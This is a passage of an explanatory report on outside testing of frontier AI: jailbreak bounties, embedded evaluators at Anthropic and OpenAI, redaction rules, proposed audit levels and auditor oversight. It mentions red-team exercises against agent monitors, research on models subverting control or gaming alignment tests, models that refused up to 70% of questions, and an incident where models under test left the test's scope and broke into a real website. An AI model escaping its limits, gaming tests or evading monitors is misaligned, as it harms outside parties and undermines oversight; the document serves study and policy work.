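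The NDAs also make it harder to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models has no clear permission to tell anyone but the developer running the bounty. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to hacking explicitly allows such warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made that programme more open because it was under pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, and the timing fits. Another possible reason is that defenders can patch software after learning of an attack, whereas there is no quick fix for a biological weapon.

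Strict terms may drive away the people these programmes want. The evidence is thin, mostly critical comments on the website Hacker News. One user there with relevant skills wrote that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Testers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

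Companies publish some totals from their testing. Anthropic reported that by January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest defences. But the public can't see how many serious jailbreaks outsiders report to each company or how quickly the company fixes them. A company could publish, for example, that it received 40 reports in a year, confirmed six and fixed five of those in a median of 12 days. Publishing these figures wouldn't help an attacker.

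Those numbers would depend on which reports the company chose to confirm, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want testers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in the published totals.

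## What outside testers may see and publish under current agreements

Bounty hunters mostly test something close to the product customers buy. A few evaluation organisations get much deeper access under private agreements. They may see unreleased models, training records and internal test results, which lets them check claims that nobody else outside the company can. But the company limits what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened those limits for a handful of evaluators.

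The new agreements mainly concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, and have less to do with jailbreaks. They still matter for jailbreak findings because they test whether readers can rely on a report when they can't see much of its evidence.

### Contracts that require the company's approval

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before they publish anything, OpenAI must approve it and checks it for confidential information and factual mistakes. By default, evaluators get models that are public or ready for release. If a test requires more, OpenAI may provide a version with fewer safeguards or let them read the model's written reasoning.

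The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside this description treat as confidential anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using an unreleased model, or an unreleased version of one. If an evaluator finds a universal jailbreak a month before launch and OpenAI fixes it in time, the evaluator needs written permission to report it, even after the launch, because the public never got the version it worked on. The same applies if the finding is so serious that OpenAI cancels the launch. The contract therefore places the tightest restrictions on the findings that do the most to change a company's plans. Another excerpt ends the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

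The excerpts also include a clause that makes the contract's terms confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause might not be allowed to tell readers what it agreed to leave out.

OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular under its review process. But outsiders see only the approved reports, so they can't tell whether OpenAI refused others.

Anthropic recently had similar powers over a review by METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After getting Anthropic's comments, they made minor wording changes and improved part of their method, but changed none of their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's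 internal version of the report.

Companies also sometimes cooperate with outsiders who try to break their defences. METR published accounts of two three-week exercises in 2026 against the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### METR's new terms at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and has company equipment and desks. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

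Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is talking to others. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

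One of two reports METR published on 5 November estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

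The other report is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic presumably didn't welcome that second conclusion, so its publication is some evidence that METR can publish findings the company dislikes.

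Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review, although it could have blocked the whole document. It redacted a great deal from these reports, after giving up its veto. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators had seen much more. A study of staffing and computing power contains many more secrets than a review based on one internal report. Deeper access can therefore produce a better-supported conclusion that is harder for outsiders to check.

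The right to redact is also broader in practice than "narrow" suggests. For the risk review, METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which could include almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. METR's main protection is that it may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends significantly on the hidden material. Readers can then tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

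On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redacted research report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

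That reason may be sincere, but it would justify withholding almost anything useful to a competitor. It also doesn't explain why nobody outside Anthropic and METR could check the redacted evidence. As with the withheld cryptographic work, a second team could read everything in confidence and publish only whether it agreed.

### OpenAI's four pilots

After Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same with "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

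- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during OpenAI's internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
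- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it explains that it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

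OpenAI gives each assessor the resources it considers necessary for the agreed work. These can include source code, training data, monitoring records, conversations with staff and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). Assessors have some freedom within these limits. For example, METR will set its own priorities for the training run it examines.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

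Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. If its agreed access doesn't cover those records, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published misunderstandings and rumours, but OpenAI also decides which records Apollo can use to check what it hears.

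| | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Public or release-ready models by default, more if a test needs it | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data, monitoring records and staff |
| Company veto | Yes, through written approval | No | No, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |
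| What evaluators can say about the limits | Contract terms are confidential | Whether findings depended on redacted material | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions |

The most useful change, in the last row, lets an evaluator describe its restrictions so that readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. The older contracts may have ruled this out. Describing the restrictions reveals almost no confidential information, so the company has little reason to deny this permission to any outside tester, including those who look for jailbreaks.

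The access has disappointed many observers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz calls the partners credible and the research valuable, but thinks the agreements don't meet the September pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If so, an inconclusive report from Apollo should not be taken as a sign that the models are safe.

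### Money and future access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with free use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November research report, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR is funded by donors and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to turn down a contract.

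Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. Goodfire's situation shows why ownership matters. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its relationship with a client that might someday buy it is still awkward.

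Companies may now have more influence over evaluators through access than through money. An evaluator whose pilot lasts six weeks or four months needs the company's agreement to come back, and it can't study an unreleased model anywhere else. A company could punish a critical report by not renewing the arrangement. Nothing so far shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but the risk would be smaller if access ran for a fixed term of several years, or if the company had to explain publicly why it had ended an arrangement.

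### What each side wants from the terms

In September OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. One priority is to check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would judge the evidence and check whether staff had followed the conditions in the argument.

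Another priority is to test safeguards against jailbreaks with "grey box" access, which generally means testers know more about how a system works than a customer does, but less than an employee. This part of the plan could do the most to verify jailbreak findings. However, the first pilots focus on models during training and internal use, so testers who study jailbreaks by customers may still have to work under the older kind of contract.

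OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes, and let them request redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard gives evaluators some bargaining power, because without one a company can choose whichever evaluator accepts the weakest terms, and an evaluator that insists on publishing loses the work.

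A company can delay publication to fix a flaw and still be transparent if the delay has an end date. If it can extend the delay until it considers the flaw fixed, it could delay publication indefinitely, because many jailbreaks have no complete fix. Redactions can also conflict with transparency. Removing a working prompt protects the public, but a company that also removes the success rate is mostly protecting itself.

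Transluce's disclosure policy sets no notice period for flaws such as deception and manipulation, the subject of its OpenAI pilot. But confidentiality agreements override that policy, so in practice OpenAI's terms determine when the public learns about any problems.

Evaluators also object to the kind of testing that companies used to offer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. Over 100 experts raised their own complaints in an open letter that month.

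Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, and doesn't think safety standards can develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

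If Cotra is right, Anthropic's approach of showing evidence to a few evaluators can't fully replace publication, however honest the evaluators are. Two competent teams could read the same confidential records and disagree, and nobody else could tell which had the better argument. Her objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because a claim that a bypass works in 35% of attempts on a particular version is precise enough for a second team to confirm or refute in private.

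### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers already have the skills and computing power to test frontier models, so they could replicate tests without much new funding. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, invented facts and scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the user or developer doesn't share. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly in long simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so the tests could run. The results therefore describe the models better than the products customers used.

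Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoided making each other look bad when they tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did well at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but less well than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. In OpenAI's test for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their number of false answers low but made them less useful.

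A company that reports a rival's strengths is acting against its own commercial interest, which makes that part of its report more credible. Its criticisms deserve more caution, because developers design internal tests around the behaviour and weaknesses of their own models, and a test that works well on one company's model can misjudge another's. Anthropic compared findings mainly because there are far too many possible scenarios for any single team to explore.

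In the exercise, each company ran its own tests on the other's publicly available models. Neither tried to replicate the other's published jailbreak results, and neither gave the other anything like the access to internal records that METR got at Anthropic a year later. The exercise still showed that competitors can test each other and publish useful results quickly without revealing a working attack.

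The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic also shows the value of agreeing beforehand to publish. Outsiders argued for weeks about Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 without having read it, whereas readers could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their own published accounts. But each company knew that the other was about to publish results about its models, which encourages fairness and may encourage politeness. One exercise between two willing companies can't show how rivals would behave if one found something that could force the other's product off the market.

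### When models under test reached real systems

Companies have good reasons to control outside testing that are unrelated to embarrassing reports. In July 2026, for example, models escaped the intended limits of two sets of outside tests (OpenAI, 2026).

UK AISI tested how well models could break into simulated networks. It switched off their classifiers and gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services, and the rest involved another company's models. Security monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and UK AISI contained it within about an hour.

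Irregular's tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. The fictional target in one test happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified the people affected. By 4 August, when OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data.

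Both accidents came from conditions that evaluators need to measure what a model can do, such as reduced safeguards and realistic surroundings. A mistake can do more harm when the test imitates a real attack more closely. Neither case involved an evaluator leaking a secret or publishing something dangerous. OpenAI responded by planning to review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and how quickly outside testers must report incidents.

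OpenAI had a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so these accidents don't show that outside testers are more careless than developers. Apollo says the OpenAI incident arose much earlier in development than the stages outside testers had usually been able to examine. Containment has to improve wherever the tests take place.

Theft is a different concern, because an evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and most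 of its own staff can't see information at the strictest level.

Embedding evaluators addresses part of this problem. If METR's staff read Anthropic's records on Anthropic's computers, METR doesn't have to store copies. But Anthropic could in principle see what the evaluators search for and which files they open. An agreement could bar Anthropic's managers from looking at the logs of this activity unless there was a security incident.

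Anthropic has since resumed outside hacking tests with new security requirements for the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. METR can probably pay for stronger security, but a university laboratory with three researchers may not be able to. If companies apply such requirements to every kind of test, fewer independent teams will be able to replicate a finding. Matching the requirements to each test's risk would avoid much of this loss, because a team checking a jailbreak on a public model doesn't need the same protection as one running an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

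## Proposals for independent auditors and for supervising them

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their own terms, and readers have no common scale for comparing how thorough each evaluation was. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues want to replace these individual agreements with accredited auditors, four standard levels of scrutiny and a body that checks the auditors' work. Brundage founded a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote the idea. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute plans pilot audits but doesn't intend to become the auditor itself.

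Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would gain business from the plan, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an insurance start-up. They know the practical problems well, but they have a reason to want more audits.

### From secret evidence to a public conclusion

In the earlier example, a company said it had fixed Ines's jailbreak within two days, before any customer exploited it. To audit this claim, the auditor and the company first agree on the scope, meaning the exact claims, products and dates the audit covers. The auditor then writes down the tests and what would count as a pass, before seeing any results.

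Auditors also need access to the company's records and engineers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow financial auditors in counting a refused request against the company unless it had a good reason to refuse.

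After the tests, the auditor writes in a draft report that the fix took four days and that one product kept no logs. The company may then correct factual mistakes. It shows that the fix reached its website on day two and its programming interface on day four, and the auditor checks this and amends the draft. The company also asks the auditor to delete the sentence about the missing logs. The auditor keeps the sentence because it is true, and records the objection.

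The company's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. Other officials might get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else gets a summary, which the company may write if the auditor attests that it is fair. In this example, the summary might say that the company fixed the flaw on its website in two days and elsewhere in four, and that the auditor found no exploitation in the logs it examined, but that one product had no logs. Customers could see from this that both of the company's original claims were too strong, and the summary would give an attacker almost no useful information.

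### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of such a summary also need to know how much the auditor accepted without verifying. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | It found no glaring problem in the one system it tested |
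| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's workings, samples of logs, safety arguments, incident records, staff in several departments | That the areas it didn't sample are similar, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and safety decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no major training run or serious safety gap |
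| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or secretly broken well-studied cryptography | The claims hold even if the company tried hard to deceive |

The two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only the two higher ones are designed to catch fraud. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

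The reservation about cryptography in the bottom row probably seems less remote now than it did in January. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in algorithms they haven't named, so outsiders can't tell whether an AAL-4 audit would depend on any of those algorithms.

Higher levels also guard against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusion is correct for what it examined but doesn't hold for the company as a whole. An auditor might test the flagship model while a business customer uses a version with weaker safeguards, or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit. A product can also have excellent safeguards while the company stores the model so carelessly that a thief could copy it and run it without them.

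### One safeguard claim at each level

Suppose the company claims that its new classifier blocks Ines's technique at least 99% of the time. Anthropic made a similar claim about Fable 5 in June without giving the number of attempts.

An AAL-1 auditor could test this directly. It would first switch the classifier off and confirm that the technique still works, since otherwise it could not attribute later failures to the classifier. It would then switch the classifier on and try many new wordings. If 299 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 1%. The auditor could report that the claim held for one version of the model in one month, but it would have to take the company's word that customers get the same version.

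At AAL-2 the auditor would check that by comparing the statistical signature of the model on sale with that of the model it tested, rerunning a sample of the company's own tests and reading the records of the decision to release the fix. It could then say that the company tested the fix as described and that the products it sampled included the fix. With AAL-3 monitoring, the auditor would notice if someone later loosened the classifier to reduce customer complaints. An AAL-4 auditor could also rule out a hidden copy of the model running without the classifier.

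None of this shows whether a more skilled attacker could rework the technique. The higher levels increase confidence in what the company did, but finding new jailbreaks depends on skill and effort, which an auditor could bring at any level. For a narrow claim like this one, most of the value probably comes from a good AAL-1 test and the check that customers have the same version. Even that could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars as a separate audit, so it makes more sense to check many fixes in one engagement.

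### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 were out of reach

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The main difficulty for auditors is that they can check every document they receive and still not know what the company left out. Misconduct can be easy to hide, since someone can disable a safeguard with a small change or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. One remedy is to pay whistleblowers. Another is to account for all the company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would leave a gap in the figures, but doing this reliably is hard.

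Confidentiality is a second problem because the records that would prove a claim often contain the company's most valuable secrets. Conditions can also change within seconds, so the auditor needs continuous monitoring that the company can't secretly alter. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves might help with both confidentiality and monitoring, but as of January, researchers had tried confidential evaluations with enclaves only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

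Companies have since piloted parts of this. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' written reasoning. It gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a Google DeepMind trial of testing in cryptographically secure environments.

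The METR team that Anthropic hosted this autumn comes closest to AAL-3 in one respect, since Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as a low-tech way to monitor a company continuously. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, the authority to examine anything, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. No published pilot has all of these, and the most in-depth ones look more like AAL-2.

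### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it

Under most proposals, an auditor's fee must not depend on its findings. Illinois included this rule in its law requiring annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still hires the auditor, which may be lenient so that it is hired again the next year.

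The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

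The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The remeasuring may have mattered a lot. Some AI claims can be checked in a similar way, because a second team can rerun a sample of jailbreak attempts much as an inspector can remeasure a chimney. Rechecking a judgement about a company's safety culture would be much harder.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund AI audits without having companies pay their auditors directly. Insurers or businesses that use the models could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a small levy. Ten AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would cost $10 million, or 0.01% of revenue for an industry that earned $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one option because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.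 So far, the legislation has mostly left companies paying their own auditors.

I'd expect a levy with random assignment to work best for verifying safeguards.

It comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Insurers also want accurate findings, but only about losses they would have to cover, and no policy is likely to cover the full cost of a biological attack.

Financial auditors have a rule of thumb that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might need to be higher for AI. An auditor could also take on other clients, as long as it doesn't sell advice to the companies it audits.

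An evaluator can depend on companies for more than access to the models it assesses. METR, for example, uses access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon in its own research and engineering.

### Staff, liability and expiry dates

People often move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. California's AB 1405, which the governor signed in September, sets up a register of AI auditors. In the June version of the bill, as summarised by CalMatters, auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. That leaves them free to apply as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but acknowledge that long ones could exclude much of the available talent. They suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties and owns no shares in the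 company.

Competence is harder to write into a rule. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law requires "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. A firm could meet that requirement by hiring one good expert for a month. A more direct check for jailbreak testing is to give candidates a system with known flaws and count how many they find.

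Auditors could also be sued. A company might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and someone harmed by a dangerous product might sue the auditor that had approved it. Since auditors are much smaller than developers, they might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which need auditing most. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour a safe harbour, which would protect auditors from liability if they followed good practice. If this protection were too generous, neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable when something went wrong.

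An audit's conclusions should also expire. Under the proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and classifier settings, and would lapse or drop a level when one of them changes significantly. There is no agreed definition of a significant change. If every small update to a classifier voided the certificate, companies would have a reason to delay fixes. It might be better for the auditor to rerun a fixed set of test prompts automatically and do a full review only if the results change.

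### A supervisor for the auditors

Accounting shows why auditors need supervision. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it. The risk of ruin evidently didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, although Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's own collapse as proof that auditors stake their reputations on their work.

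After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish bad practice. Brundage and colleagues note that its inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, so supervision has exposed poor audits but not eliminated them. The same law also restricted the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit, but auditors still depend on the companies that hire them.

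Letting companies certify themselves can be worse. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise AI auditors. It would accredit auditors, inspect them, fine them and withdraw their credentials, and the government would have the final say over its standards. It could pay its staff more than the civil service does, which matters because the regulated companies are so rich. To make it harder to capture, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them. One way to inspect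 an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion. The nonprofit could publish the result without revealing any of the evidence.

Accreditation would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and add certificates in fields such as biosecurity. California has begun with the register. A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for the organisations that verify AI systems. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme.

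The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, the Chamber's representative said that without objective standards a register would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". She had a point, because a place on the register could look like a mark of quality before anyone had defined what a good audit is. The companion law partly answers her objection, provided the standards are ready before companies start advertising that they have passed a registered audit.

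### Demand from insurers and public buyers

Without a legal requirement, companies will commission thorough audits mainly if somebody important asks for them. Insurers could encourage audits by charging less to cover audited systems. Some have instead begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and others sell special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, so that businesses know which risks they carry themselves.

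In October the American accountants' professional body, AICPA, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification may be valuable to a company deciding whether to use an AI agent. Whether a model's safeguards would stop a terrorist is a separate question, and a buyer could easily confuse the two.

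Governments could require an audit at a stated level before buying AI for hospitals or the armed forces. American agencies may not need new powers to do this, because Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on procurement and performance measurement already let them demand rigorous, continuing evaluation. But some developers sell little or nothing to governments, and a model can be dangerous inside a company before it has any customers.

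### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* was published in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to give evaluators access, and is about how to make sure the results are useful. The difference between access and evidence matters for jailbreaks. Suppose an auditor reads every entry in a company's misuse log and finds no successful attacks. If the log contains only what the classifier flagged, it omits the attacks that fooled the classifier, so despite having complete access to the log, the auditor still doesn't know whether any attacks succeeded.

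*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what they measured and which claims those measurements support. This is difficult because, as Cotra points out, training can teach a model to score well on a company's alignment tests by gaming them. More access to the scores wouldn't reveal this, but access to the training records might.

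Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, since they want auditors to choose their own measures and methods. But their levels still rank audits largely by access and duration. An AAL-2 audit with weak attacks could be less informative about a safeguard than an AAL-1 audit by an expert red team. Auditors who test a safeguard should therefore also report the smallest success rate their tests would probably have detected, and how skilled the attackers were.

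Experts are scarce, though the shortage is perhaps less severe for this kind of work than for others. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent frontier safety evaluation. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so ten projects of that size would need only five or six person-years, although a full audit would take more. The supply of experts who are free of conflicts of interest and available at short notice is probably a tighter limit than the total hours of work. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the skills.

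In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) says that AI's capabilities are increasingly outpacing anyone's capacity to check them, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Such tools would let less experienced auditors do competent work. They would also encourage superficial compliance, because developers could train their models to pass the tests. An auditor could use the public tests for comparison and keep a second set private.

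A weak audit can also be worse than none if people rely on it. Accountants call one version of this the expectations gap, where the public thinks an audit guarantees that there was no fraud but the auditor promised only reasonable assurance. Torchbearer Community, a campaigning group, adds that even a trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it, and reports that METR's chief executive has said METR's work hasn't yet provided meaningful oversight. Stating the assurance level in plain words would narrow the expectations gap but wouldn't oblige a company to fix anything, and the Belfer Center's study suggests that companies seldom show that they have fixed problems. An auditor could at least be required to return after a fixed period and publish whether the company had dealt with each problem.

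## Cryptographic proof of a finding that stays secret

People who rely on an audit have to trust the auditor, because they can't see the evidence. Cryptography can reduce how much they have to take on trust. With little computation, a tester can prove that a secret report existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. A company can also prove what score a secret model got on a test, though this takes far more computation.

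### Committing to a report

Ines wants to keep her document-forging technique secret for 60 days while the developer works on a fix. She also wants to be able to prove afterwards that she had the technique from the start. She can do this with a commitment:

1. She picks a long random value *r*, say 256 bits, and keeps it secret.
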